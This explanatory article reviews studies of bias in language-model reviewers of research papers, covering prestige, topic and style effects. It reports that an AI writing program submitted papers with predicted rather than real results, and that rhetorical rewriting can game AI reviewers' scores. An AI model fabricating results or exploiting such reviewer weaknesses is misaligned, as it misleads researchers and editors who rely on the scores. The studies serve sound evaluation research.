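The fourth result would have counted as significant on its own. Correcting for all 40 tests makes the thresholds much stricter, starting at 0.00125. Only the same three results pass, although nine of the 40 had p-values below 0.05.

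All three differences are tiny. The editor scored women 0.2% to 0.3% below men, and at less prestigious universities it scored Black authors 0.3% below white ones, about a quarter of a point out of 100. The reviewer also scored Black authors 0.2% lower on the social science papers, a difference that is significant in a separate set of tests by field. The September version reported that Black authors at elite universities had a rejection rate 1.2 percentage points higher than white ones, with a p-value of 0.027. After correction, the p-value is 0.914.

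### What the revision took back

*Prestige over merit* described "a strong and consistent institutional-prestige bias" in its September 2025 abstract and stressed that papers from less prestigious universities faced a significantly higher risk of rejection. The August 2026 revision calls most of the rejection effects fragile, and some of the reasons for that fragility were already visible in the first version.

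That version's most striking claim was that revealing the author's identity cut rejections by about 25%. The reviewer recommended rejecting 8.2% of the anonymous versions and 6.7% of the named ones. But there were only 500 anonymous responses, of which 41 were rejections, and a 6.7% rate would have meant 33 or 34. A simple test of the difference, reported in the September appendix, gives a p-value of 0.218. The 25% figure was also too high because the researchers divided their estimated drop of 1.7 percentage points by the overall rejection rate. Dividing by the higher rate for anonymous papers would have given 21%.

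The rejection penalty for less prestigious universities was half a percentage point, or about 200 extra rejections in 40,000 responses. In the September version, this estimate had a standard error (its typical random error) of one hundredth of a point, so it was about 50 standard errors from zero. In a plain comparison in the appendix, it was about three standard errors from zero. The main analysis grouped responses by university as well as by author, which can badly understate the uncertainty when there are only four universities.

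For the field results, the revision groups responses only by the 40 author names. With this grouping, the rejection penalty in biology, which the September text reported as significant, has a p-value of 0.062 before any correction. Of the 65 tests in the field analysis, 15 have p-values below 0.05 and six pass the Holm procedure. None of the six concerns rejection. Four are prestige penalties on scores: the editor's in all three fields and the reviewer's in the physical sciences. The reviewer's penalty in biology narrowly misses, at 0.058.

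The editor's overall penalty also fell from 1.6% to 1.0%. The 1.0% figure is consistent with the average scores, which are the same in both versions.

An elite affiliation helped women more than it helped men. At the less prestigious universities, the reviewer rejected women 0.6 points more often than men and scored them 0.2% lower. At the elite universities, it rejected women 1.0 points less often than men and scored them 0.4% higher. None of these four gaps is significant on its own after correction, but the gender gap differs significantly between the two kinds of university, with corrected p-values of 0.013 for rejection and 0.024 for scores.

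Those two results depend on how the researchers grouped their tests. They corrected the 65 field tests, the 40 tests within kinds of university and the 20 tests of differences between those kinds as separate families. Pooling all 125 would make the Holm procedure stop before it reached either result. Separate families are defensible, since no rule settles which tests belong together, but results that depend on this choice need a second experiment. These two probably also depend on the three biology papers, since those papers seem to account for nearly all the rejections.

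### What 8,000 invented CVs reveal

To find out where the prestige penalty comes from, Howell and colleagues had a model write 8,000 academic CVs for the same authors, five for each combination of name, university and field. For each person, the model generated a doctoral university, an academic rank, a number of publications and citation figures. It later generated 216,420 fictional publications in small batches so that the researchers could check whether the individual papers matched the summary figures.

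The model gave people at elite universities an average of 39 publications and the others 15. It also gave the elite group's papers more citations in their first year (15.0 against 6.3 each) and made that group's odds of having tenure about 26 times as high. Citation counts calculated from the invented publications had nearly the same gap. The tenure gap is the reverse of the pattern in national figures the researchers cite, where tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

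These CVs show that a model can associate prestigious universities with successful careers, but not that the association lowered anyone's score. GPT-4.1 nano wrote the CVs, and a different model judged the papers. The prompt also included each university's prestige (high or low), the person's gender and race, and an instruction to make the result realistic. A model that writes a modest CV after receiving the label "low prestige" may just be following its instructions.

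The CVs also gave women fewer publications than men, an average of 24.5 compared with 29.6. White academics averaged 34, while Black, Hispanic and Asian academics averaged between 24 and 27. If such associations directly affected judgements of papers, women and non-white authors should also have scored noticeably lower, but the gender and race gaps in the paper scores are mostly close to zero.

Howell and colleagues suggest that post-training corrected for gender and race but not for prestige. This is plausible, because developers test their models for sexism and racism, but probably few have checked for bias toward prestigious universities. However, neither this experiment nor the nine-model audit can test the idea, because neither included a model without post-training. The signals also differed in strength. "Harvard" is an explicit affiliation, while a name like Darius Mosby only suggests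 race, so the model may have made less use of the name.

In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured researchers from the Global South, while two small open models favoured those from the Global North. Stronger post-training in the large models could explain the difference, but so could their size or training data, and the paper leaves these explanations as hypotheses.

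### Is prestige useful information?

A critic could accept all these numbers but deny that they show a fault. If Harvard researchers produce better work on average, the affiliation is evidence about the parts of a paper that a reviewer cannot verify, and ignoring it would make the scores less accurate.

This argument has a respectable statistical basis. Suppose a reviewer's reading of a paper points to a score of 80, but such readings are sometimes wrong. Papers from the author's university average 76 if it is an elite one and 66 if it is not. A sensible estimate might give the reading a weight of 90% and the university's average a weight of 10%:

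elite university: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 76 = 79.6

less prestigious university: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 66 = 78.6

The gap is one point, close to the gap in the audit, even though this reviewer doesn't dislike any university. If the averages and weights are right, the adjusted scores will be closer to the truth over many papers than the unadjusted ones. By the same argument, a reviewer with more information about a paper should rely less on the university. In the audit, the reviewer prompts supplied abstracts for comparison and produced the smaller penalty, but the two roles also differed in other ways.

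Howell and colleagues reply that every version of a paper had the same text, so only the author line can explain a difference in score. This shows that the scores depended on something other than the paper's quality. Prestige might still be informative about quality in real submissions, but the experiment could not test this because the researchers assigned universities at random, which removed any link between the two.

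A better answer to the critic starts from the task, which was to judge the manuscript's novelty, rigour, correctness, clarity and contribution. If a good laboratory led to a better experiment, most of the benefit should already be in the manuscript, so adding credit for the laboratory counts it twice. Even if adjusting scores for prestige improves accuracy on average, it takes a point from every excellent paper written at Stanislaus. And since publications help to make a university prestigious, scores that reward prestige would strengthen the evidence for using it.

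The critic's case is stronger for an editor choosing which of a thousand manuscripts to read first than for a reviewer assessing one complete paper. In both cases the difference is bias as defined earlier. Whether an institution should tolerate some bias for the sake of accuracy is a separate question.

### A test on transplantation papers

Medicine is a natural place to look for the same effect because human reviewers have shown it there. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025), in *The present and future of peer review*, describe a comparison in which reviewers of medical conference abstracts favoured prestigious institutions when they could see the authors' affiliations. They also warn that small biases can accumulate into large disparities because peer review involves many people whose decisions interact.

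In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (JMIR AI, 2026), Shen, Wang and colleagues found no affiliation bias. They collected 200 papers on organ transplantation, 50 from each quarter of a journal ranking, and asked five open models to guess which quarter each paper's journal belonged to. Each model saw every paper three times: with no affiliation, with a prestigious one (the US National Institutes of Health), and with a less prestigious one (the Walter Reed Army Institute). No model's guesses differed significantly between the three versions, although the differences for two models were close to significant.

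The study could easily have missed a small bias. The Walter Reed institute is a well-known centre of military medicine, so the contrast in prestige was weak. The models were also bad at the task. In the main test they named the right quarter 25% to 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They were within one quarter of the right answer in 75% to 84% of cases, but always answering "second quarter" would give 75%. Most models also put nearly all the papers in the middle two quarters, which can hide a bias.

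The statistical test also made bias harder to detect because it treated the three versions as separate groups of 200 papers each. With groups that small, a typical random difference between two averages is about 0.1 standard deviations. The editor's prestige penalty in *Prestige over merit* was 0.08, so the test would usually have missed a bias that size.

The published counts lean slightly towards prestige. All five models placed more papers in the top two quarters under the National Institutes of Health than under Walter Reed. Qwen 2.5 had the largest gap, with 71 papers against 61, and the other four had gaps of two to four papers. Across all five models, the shares were 53.6% and 51.5%. Five gaps in the same direction could be luck, since five coin tosses all land the same way about once in 16 tries. But Shen and colleagues go too far when they call the models free of affiliation bias,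 because their data are compatible both with no bias in medicine and with a bias as small as the penalty in PNAS papers.

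## Which research topics score high and low in 73,489 life-science articles

An auditor can test for author bias by changing the name on a paper, but a test for topic bias has to compare different papers because changing the topic changes the paper itself. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) compared 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals. The Swiss publisher MDPI owns all 15, which rules out differences between publishers. Thelwall drew 5,000 articles at random from each journal from 2020 to 2023, except for *Medicina*, which had only 3,489. Stopping at 2023 excluded most articles with text written by LLMs.

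OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's smaller Gemma 3 27B, both 2025 models with downloadable weights, scored every article. Their instructions used the criteria of the 2021 REF, the UK's national research assessment, and its scale from 1* (recognised nationally) to 4* (world-leading), with fractions allowed. Each model scored each article five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text, and Thelwall averaged each set of five. The prompt did not favour any kind of research, unlike the prompts in *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (2025), which instructed the model to take a particular view of social science before it scored an article.

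### How the word test works

To find topics without choosing them in advance, Thelwall split the articles at the median score and checked whether each word in the titles and abstracts was more common in one half than in the other. When GPT-OSS scored the abstracts, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher-scoring articles and 3.2% of the lower-scoring ones, for a total of 4,464 articles.

These percentages imply about 38,500 articles in the higher half and 35,000 in the lower. The halves are probably unequal because many articles share the median score. If the word were unrelated to the score, it would appear in 6.1% of each half, or about 2,340 higher-scoring and 2,125 lower-scoring articles. The actual counts are about 3,350 and 1,115.

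The chi-squared statistic measures this mismatch across four groups of articles: higher-scoring with and without the word, and lower-scoring with and without it. Each group contributes the squared gap between its actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count, and the four contributions add up to 973. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 in only 5% of tests, so chance is very unlikely to explain a value this large.

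Testing every word would still produce many false alarms, so Thelwall applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a multiple-testing correction less strict than Holm's. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with twice that threshold, and so on. Every result up to the last one at or below its threshold counts as significant. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, whereas Holm's procedure limits the chance of having any.

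A large statistic does not always mean a large relative difference, because common words reach high values more easily. "Strain" appears in 4.5% of higher-scoring articles and 2.0% of lower-scoring ones, and "these" appears in 35.4% and 29.0%, but both words have a value of 342.

### Viruses and genes high, surveys and students low

The table shows some of the strongest results for GPT-OSS. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows approximately what share of the articles containing each word are in the higher-scoring half. For a word unrelated to the score, that share would be 52%.

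| Word | Higher-scoring articles | Lower-scoring articles | Share in higher half |
|---|---|---|---|
| genome | 5.2% | 1.6% | 78% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% | 75% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% | 68% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% | 67% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% | 64% |
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% | 61% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% | 46% |
| hospital | 2.4% | 5.6% | 32% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% | 27% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% | 20% |

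Research on molecules and cells tends to score high, and research on people low. Patient studies are only slightly below average, while studies of students score much lower. When Thelwall sorted the articles into 25 clusters by wording, the virus cluster scored highest, but clusters on Covid-19 and health scored lowest. The kind of study therefore seems to matter more than the subject. Many Covid-19 articles from those years were probably surveys or reviews of hospital records.

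The word "we" has the largest statistic, 1,973. It often appears in phrases such as "Here we show", while lower-scoring abstracts more often contain "was", "were" and headings such as "Objectives" and "Methods". *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) found the same association in scores given by human experts and attributed it to house style, since "we" appears in 99% of abstracts in *Nature* and 94% in *The Lancet*. House style is a weaker explanation for the MDPI articles, because "we" is also associated with higher scores within 11 of the 15 journals. The models may be responding to the wording itself, or laboratory scientists may write "we" more often than clinicians do. An auditor could test this by rewriting abstracts, since wording, unlike topic, can change without changing the content.

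Surveys and students also score low in two different fields. Thelwall (2025), in *Can ChatGPT replace citations for quality evaluation of academic articles and journals?*, had ChatGPT-4o mini score 5,925 abstracts from 24 library and information science journals. Articles about libraries, students and surveys tended to score low, and those with theory, statistics, experiments or algorithms scored high. Thelwall and Nunkoo (2025), in *Evaluating the quality of tourism research using ChatGPT*, used the same model on 19,426 articles from 50 tourism and leisure journals. Articles with experiments, theory or advanced statistics scored high, while those with surveys or convenience samples (of whoever was easiest to reach) scored low.

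Neither study had expert scores, so both compared the model's scores with citations. In tourism, surveys were also cited less. In library science, scores and citations had a correlation of 0.448 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), but articles that mentioned novelty scored high without attracting many citations. Since "novel" is also among the words most strongly associated with high scores in the MDPI data, models may give articles higher scores for claiming novelty as well as for being novel. Numbers do not seem to raise scores in general. Advanced statistics raised scores in tourism, but "p", "±" and "statistically" go with low scores in the life sciences, where they tend to indicate patient studies.

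### How large the gaps are

Journal averages give a sense of scale.

| Journal | GPT-OSS, abstract | Gemma, abstract | GPT-OSS, full text | Gemma, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Viruses* | 2.689 | 2.839 | 2.855 | 3.095 |
| *Cancers* | 2.590 | 2.803 | 2.750 | 3.048 |
| *Nutrients* | 2.426 | 2.707 | 2.603 | 2.954 |
| *Healthcare* | 2.255 | 2.526 | 2.409 | 2.803 |
| *Medicina* | 2.209 | 2.457 | 2.346 | 2.671 |
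| All 15 journals | 2.456 | 2.690 | 2.605 | 2.944 |

When GPT-OSS scored abstracts, *Viruses* averaged 0.48 points, or 22%, above *Medicina*. *Prestige over merit* found a prestige penalty of about 1% using identical papers. The gap between the journals may partly reflect better articles in *Viruses*, but if a tenth of it were bias, that bias would be about twice the prestige penalty.

*Viruses* may also be more selective than the other journals, which would raise the scores of virus research in the combined data. Thelwall therefore repeated the word test within each journal. "Novel" was associated with higher scores in five journals, and "gene" and "mice" were in four. "Patients" was associated with lower scores in six, "hospital" in five, "students" in three and "questionnaire" in two. "Cells" was associated with higher scores in two journals and lower scores in two others, so the overall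 advantage of cell research seems to come largely from differences between journals. "Qualitative", "interviews" and "thematic" were each associated with higher scores in one journal, which suggests that GPT-OSS does not mark down interview research in every journal.

The within-journal comparison assumes that a journal's articles are about equally good whatever their topic, but the word lists give some reason to doubt this. The low-scoring words include "pilot", "preliminary", "retrospective" and "single-center", and the high-scoring words include "national", "adjusted" and "multivariable". A national study that adjusts for patients' age and health is usually more rigorous than a study of one hospital's past records. Part of the gap for patient research may therefore reflect real differences in rigour.

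### Authors' countries

The words "Romania" and "Saudi" each go with lower scores in two of the journals, and rigour is a less obvious explanation here. Thelwall and Kurt (2024), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had already looked for country differences in 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published between 2003 and 2023. ChatGPT-4o mini scored each title and abstract once. Thelwall and Kurt then ran a regression in each field to estimate how the score varied with publication year, length of title and abstract, and the first author's country, holding the other factors constant each time.

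Articles with Canadian first authors scored higher in all 26 fields, significantly so in 21. Articles from most other countries with a large research output also tended to score higher, with India the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over Italy, France and Germany. Newer articles and those with longer abstracts scored higher in every field. Together, these factors explained only 12% of the variation in scores in an average field.

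The model did not receive the authors' countries, so any influence on the scores must have come through the text, perhaps through place names, phrasing or topic. Research may also be better in countries that spend more on it. Thelwall describes a 2025 publication by the same pair that took citations and journal impact into account and found higher scores for highly cited articles, articles in high-impact journals and authors from large Western countries. These associations do not establish bias either, because citations and journals partly reflect quality.

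Average scores also differed by field, with biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics at the top and veterinary science at the bottom. Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for its field and year. This would remove a bias against a whole field, but also any real difference in quality between fields. It would not help survey researchers whose field also includes laboratory work.

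### When two models disagree about a topic

Comparing two models gets around the lack of expert scores. Suppose each model's score is the article's real quality plus that model's topic bias, with some random error. Then, for any article:

GPT-OSS score − Gemma score = GPT-OSS's topic bias − Gemma's topic bias + random error

Both models scored the same articles, so an article's quality cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. If one model is more lenient overall, every difference shifts by the same amount. So if the difference varies systematically by topic, at least one model must have a topic bias.

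GPT-OSS and Gemma favoured different topics relative to each other. "Virus" appears in 7.6% of the articles GPT-OSS scored relatively generously and 4.6% of the rest. Gemma was relatively generous to machine learning and randomised trials, and "learning" appears in 4.2% of the articles it favoured and 2.0% of the others. GPT-OSS also gave relatively higher scores to abstracts that mention China, but the comparison cannot show whether GPT-OSS favours China or Gemma disfavours it.

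This argument is incomplete, because one model may use more of the scale than the other. Suppose virus papers deserve a 3.0 and other papers a 2.5, and GPT-OSS spreads its scores a fifth more widely than Gemma does. GPT-OSS would then score virus papers 0.6 points higher than other papers instead of 0.5, without any special preference for viruses. The journal averages suggest that GPT-OSS does spread its scores somewhat more widely, since *Viruses* averages 0.48 points more than *Medicina* with GPT-OSS and 0.38 with Gemma.

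But stretching the scale cannot reverse the order of two journals. From abstracts, GPT-OSS rated *Agronomy* above *Nutrients* (2.447 to 2.426), while Gemma rated *Nutrients* higher (2.707 to 2.668). With 5,000 articles from each journal, random error is unlikely to explain the reversal. Thelwall's conclusion therefore holds, although part of the virus result may come from differences in scale.

Thelwall suggests that Gemma may give more weight to rigour, which would fit its higher scores for randomised trials. If so, the two models' scores could reflect different but defensible ideas of quality, and "bias" would mean only that at least one model weights the criteria differently than an expert panel would.

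Comparing the two models also doesn't reveal any bias they share, and they agree on most topics. Gemma's ten strongest high-scoring words are all among GPT-OSS's top 17. If both models undervalued survey research by the same amount, subtracting one score from the other would hide it. Thelwall notes that larger models tend to differ less from one another, so the disagreements found here may be smaller in the leading models of 2026.

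### Abstracts against full texts

Thelwall applies the same reasoning to abstracts and full texts and concludes that each model is biased with at least one of them. Full texts raised the average score, but patient studies gained less than other articles. With Gemma, the word "patients" appears in 31.9% of the articles that scored relatively well from their abstracts and 22.2% of those that scored relatively well from their full texts. Food research gained more than average from full texts with GPT-OSS, as did soil research with Gemma.

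A full text contains information that the abstract leaves out, so even a well-calibrated grader should change some scores after reading it. But these changes should cancel out across a whole topic. Suppose ten patient studies have equally promising abstracts, but five deserve a 3 and five deserve a 2. A well-calibrated grader would give all ten a 2.5 from the abstracts, then five 3s and five 2s from the full texts, so the average would stay at 2.5. If the average for patient studies falls relative to other topics, the grader was either too generous to their abstracts or too harsh on their full texts.

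Extra information alone does not explain the topic differences, but bunching of scores near the middle of the scale might. A grader that stays close to the middle when it has little information will overrate weak topics and underrate strong ones. Both models' journal averages are slightly more spread out with full texts, which fits this explanation. Differences between inputs are therefore weaker evidence of bias than differences between the models, which ranked two journals in opposite orders.

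### Human experts also mark some topics down

Thelwall had no expert scores and so could not show whether GPT-OSS was wrong to give lower scores to research involving students or surveys. Human assessors also rate some of this research lower. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues had confidential access to individual articles' provisional 2021 REF scores and, before deleting them, ran a similar word test on 122,331 articles. In several health fields, articles containing "interviews", "themes" or "qualitative" tended to score lower. Articles containing words such as "students" and "higher education" tended to score lower across the physical and social sciences, except in education research. No word remained statistically significant after correction in any arts or humanities field, where there were far fewer articles.

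Thelwall and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the researchers may be less competent, world-leading work may be harder to produce in these areas, or assessors may not value it. For education, they add that the REF may have pushed people who mainly teach into doing research, where they compete with colleagues who have more time for it. REF ratings mattered because, at the time, only 4* work earned full funding, 3* work earned a quarter of that, and the rest earned nothing.

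Thelwall defines the correct score as the one a large group of experts would typically give, so under that definition a model that copied this pattern would not be biased. Under the definition used here, the model is accurate if the interview studies really were weaker, but it reproduces a human bias if the assessors undervalued them. That bias is harder to see because the model agrees with the experts.

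The model may give a survey a low score because it finds a weakness in that survey or because surveys usually do badly. The second approach would take points from every excellent survey, a drawback it shares with giving weight to an author's university. Thelwall also points out that experts' biases differ and partly offset one another, whereas a single model applies the same bias to every decision.

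### Clinical medicine, where the model and the experts differ

A model and the experts disagreed about patient research in clinical medicine. In *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) had ChatGPT-4o mini score the abstracts of 9,872 articles from the 2021 REF. The REF scores of individual articles no longer existed, so the researchers compared ChatGPT's scores with the average score of the department that had submitted each article. The correlation was 0.134. Perfect scoring of the articles would have reached only 0.226, because departments submit work of mixed quality.

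Genetics and cell biology scored high and patient studies scored low, as in the MDPI data. The word "trial" appears in 24.3% of the lower-scoring abstracts and 9.5% of the higher-scoring ones. The REF experts had tended to show the opposite preference on almost exactly the same articles. In the earlier word test, "randomly assigned patients" and "trial is registered with" were among the phrases most strongly associated with high expert scores in clinical medicine.

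The REF and ChatGPT averages also conflict for two departments. Leicester had the highest REF average but the sixth-lowest ChatGPT average among 31 departments. Warwick had the second-lowest REF average but the second-highest ChatGPT average. Leicester's most common journals were the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, which publish many patient trials, while Warwick's was *eLife*, a general biology journal.

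This is better evidence of bias than the MDPI results because it compares the model's scores with experts' judgments, but it has two weaknesses. The experts knew which journal had published each article and may have been swayed by famous journal names. The model may also have responded to style instead of topic. Abstracts in the leading medical journals state their results drily, while those in *eLife* sometimes explain why the findings are new and important. The articles with the lowest scores were mostly patient studies with negative results, such as a trial of a cancer drug combined with radiotherapy whose report advised against further study. Such a result can spare future patients a harmful treatment, but its abstract may sound like a failure.

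Thelwall and colleagues tried to correct the problem by changing the prompt. They told the model to be "draconian", allowed half points and added that research directly affecting human health is particularly valuable. The average score fell from 3.55 to 3.47, but the correlation with the REF averages also fell, from 0.134 to 0.117.

### Comparisons across 34 fields

*In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) is the widest comparison of model and expert scores, and it includes the humanities. It sampled up to 200 articles from each of the REF's 34 fields, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest. ChatGPT-4o mini scored each abstract 30 times. Its averages were higher than the experts' in the health and natural sciences, and lower mainly in architecture and sport. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that the model gives higher scores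 to the definite results of quantitative research, but that does not explain why it also overrated history and theology.

Correlations with the departmental averages were weakest in the arts and humanities, and only 0.08 in philosophy. This suggests inaccuracy rather than bias, since a model can rank philosophy papers almost at random without scoring them too low as a group. A model can also be biased where the correlation is high. Psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience had the highest correlation, 0.78, but the articles from the highest-scoring department were mostly neuroscience, while those from the lowest-scoring departments included work on psychotherapy and employability. Higher scores for neuroscience as a field could have produced much of that correlation.

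*In which fields do ChatGPT 4o scores align better than citations* (Thelwall, 2025) expanded the test to 107,212 articles. Scores from the larger ChatGPT-4o correlated positively with the departmental averages in 33 of the 34 fields, all except classics. In one field the correlation was higher than perfect scoring of the articles should have allowed. Thelwall suggests this happened because some strong departments specialise in topics that the model scores highly whatever the quality of the article. Neither study reports separate results for interdisciplinary work.

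These comparisons also assume that experts in different fields apply the same standard. REF panels compare their scoring across fields to keep it consistent, but machine-learning conferences have no equivalent step. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai et al., 2026) examined 50,289 papers on 219 topics from the ICLR conferences of 2021 to 2026. Knowing a paper's topic improved predictions of its acceptance even after accounting for its score and year, so papers with the same score had different chances of acceptance in different topics. If a model scores papers on one of those topics half a point lower than human reviewers do, the model may be biased against the topic, or its reviewers may be generous.

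## Papers written by models against papers written by people

Some of the differences in research scores between topics may come from wording, since abstracts containing "novel" and "we" tend to score higher. If wording matters that much, papers written by a language model should score especially well, because their prose is closest to what an LLM evaluator would write. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu et al., 2025) tested this by simulating a conference where 100 papers by people competed with 100 papers by a model.

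### The simulated conference

The human papers were real ICLR submissions, ten from each of ten topics, such as code generation, hallucination and image generation. The researchers gave each paper's keywords to a program built on two DeepSeek models. It searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote a competing paper in the conference's template. The program reported predicted results instead of running the experiments, because the models were not good enough at coding and real experiments would have taken too long.

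A second program, built on DeepSeek-R1, reviewed all the papers. Three simulated reviewers scored each one from 1 to 10, read a simulated reply from the authors and scored it again. A simulated area chair, the official who weighs the reviews, then added a seventh score. The program accepted a paper if its seven scores averaged 6 or more. In one published example, a paper on whether language models make fair predictions from tables of data received 6, 4 and 5 before the reply, 6, 5 and 5 after it, and 5 from the area chair. Its average was 5.14, so the program rejected it.

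The researchers first tried the reviewing program on 100 other ICLR submissions, half of them accepted. Its decisions matched the conference's for 73.7% of them, and its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.50. Real reviewing is harder because this sample left out papers that human reviewers had scored between 4 and 6.

| First round | Human papers | Model-written papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
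| Pairs won (8% were ties) | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The average scores differ by only 0.28 points, but the acceptance rates differ by 29 percentage points because many papers scored close to the acceptance mark of 6. A higher or lower mark would probably have produced a smaller difference in acceptance rates.

The writing program then revised rejected papers in response to their reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds. After the first revision, the average score rose from 5.79 to 6.09 for 22 model-written papers and from 5.66 to 6.02 for 35 human papers. Some of this increase probably did not come from the revisions. Papers selected for low scores often scored low partly by chance, so they tend to score higher the second time, and the researchers did not rescore unrevised papers for comparison. When the researchers checked the revised model-written papers, they found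 improvements on 81 of 174 problems that rewriting could have fixed. Every model-written paper had been accepted by the third round, but 5% of the human papers were still rejected in the sixth.

### Fifteen pairs and thirty judgments

The researchers tested whether people agreed with the program on the 15 pairs where it most favoured the model-written paper. Two judges read each pair without knowing which paper was which. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the model-written one in 33.3%.

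These percentages correspond to 17 and 10 of 30 judgments, with three ties. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in four, so the check does not establish that people prefer the human papers. It gives better evidence that they don't share the program's preference, since the program favoured the model-written paper in all 15 pairs.

Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps exaggerates even this disagreement, because any grader with some random error will look worst on its most extreme scores. A random sample of pairs would have avoided this. But the researchers also removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise them, which probably made those papers less convincing. Only seven of the 13 judges had reviewed papers before, and three were co-authors of the study.

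### Results from experiments nobody ran

The model-written papers had invented results, which made them worthless as evidence however well they read, so the program was wrong to accept any of them. But these mistakes were failures to detect missing work rather than a preference for a style. The human judges also chose the paper with invented results in a third of cases.

The predicted results also make it harder to compare styles. Real experiments often give mixed results, while a model can predict that its method will do best on every test. A reviewer who believed those numbers would have good reason to score the paper higher. To isolate style, the researchers could have had the model write up the human authors' experiments.

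*AI-AI Bias* (2024) compared abstracts written by people and by models for the same papers. Models read real papers with the abstracts removed and wrote new abstracts of roughly the original length. Other models then chose between the two versions when recommending a paper for a literature review. They generally preferred the model's abstract, though only slightly when GPT-3.5 had written it. Since both abstracts described the same research, the preference must have come from the abstracts themselves.

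The results section may also have had little influence on the scores in the simulation. Li, Gu and colleagues built their reviewing program on AgentReview, an earlier system that Ye and colleagues had tested with incomplete papers. AgentReview gave an average score of 5.82 to whole papers and 5.76 to the title, abstract and introduction alone. That test used GPT-4o, so DeepSeek-R1 may have given the experiments more weight. But a reviewer that scores an introduction almost as highly as a whole paper is unlikely to detect that the experiments were never run.

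A reviewer that sees only the text cannot compare it with the actual results, as *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out, so better reading alone would not solve this. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues on detecting hidden flaws in the methods of AI-produced research. Half the cases were flawed, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Audits based on the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time, and access to records of the work raised this to 81.5%.

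*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that newer models write better papers, but an automated reviewer scored the papers. If such reviewers give higher scores to model-written prose, part of the reported improvement may be in style.

### Which features of style matter

Li, Gu and colleagues traced the program's preference to the model-written papers being more concise, more varied in vocabulary and in some ways more complex. The model-written papers averaged about 4,600 words, compared with 5,500 for the human papers, and had shorter sentences. Distinct words made up 43% of their text, compared with 26% for the human papers. They used longer words but fewer subordinate clauses, so the added complexity was more in their vocabulary than in their sentences.

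Several of these features correlated with the scores across all 200 papers. The strongest correlation, 0.28 for varied vocabulary, accounts for only about 8% of the variation in scores. It is also weak evidence that varied vocabulary raises scores. The model-written papers scored higher, so any feature that distinguishes them from the human-written ones will correlate with the scores when the two groups are pooled. Varied vocabulary would appear to raise scores even if the model-written papers scored higher because of their predicted results.

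The researchers' polishing test is more informative. A model reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a rise nearly as large as the original gap between human and model-written papers. The starting average suggests that these were weaker papers, which tend to score higher when rescored anyway. However, scores rose further as more of the text was polished, and rescoring alone would not cause that. The test shows that rewording raises scores, but it doesn't show which of the many changed features are responsible.

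*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six features separately. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each of 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, and each rewrite changed one feature in one of two opposite directions. Five models then scored the originals and the rewrites. The table gives the average change in score on a ten-point scale.

| Feature | More of it | Less of it |
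|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable evidence | +0.29 | −0.30 |
| Confident claims of novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 |
| Broad claims about where the results apply | +0.14 | −0.29 |
| Prominent list of contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 |
| Formal technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 |
| Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Sophisticated vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference, which casts doubt on part of the explanation in *LLM-REVal*. Confidence mattered much more. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve the findings, but the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations and code, so some changes in meaning may have gone undetected.

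Rewarding good presentation is not always bias, because a clearer paper deserves a better mark for clarity. People like edited prose too. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred abstracts that a model had edited, while human-written and fully model-written abstracts each got 27% to 28%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also found that readers tended to prefer model-improved scientific text, especially for its clarity.

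In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, rewrites that emphasised evidence and confidently claimed novelty changed the scores for soundness and contribution more than the score for presentation. The research itself had not become sounder, so this fits the definition of bias. A stricter prompt that told the models not to reward presentation for its own sake lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently reduce the effect of the rewrites. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) explains that abstracts are a particular risk because a model can recognise a claim of originality there but cannot verify it.

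Two other experiments found that rewriting raises scores. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) measured an average gain of 0.45 points across 60 papers, although some rewrites added interpretations that the findings did not support. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording the abstract alone significantly raised ratings for about 38% of papers. The average gain among those papers was 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

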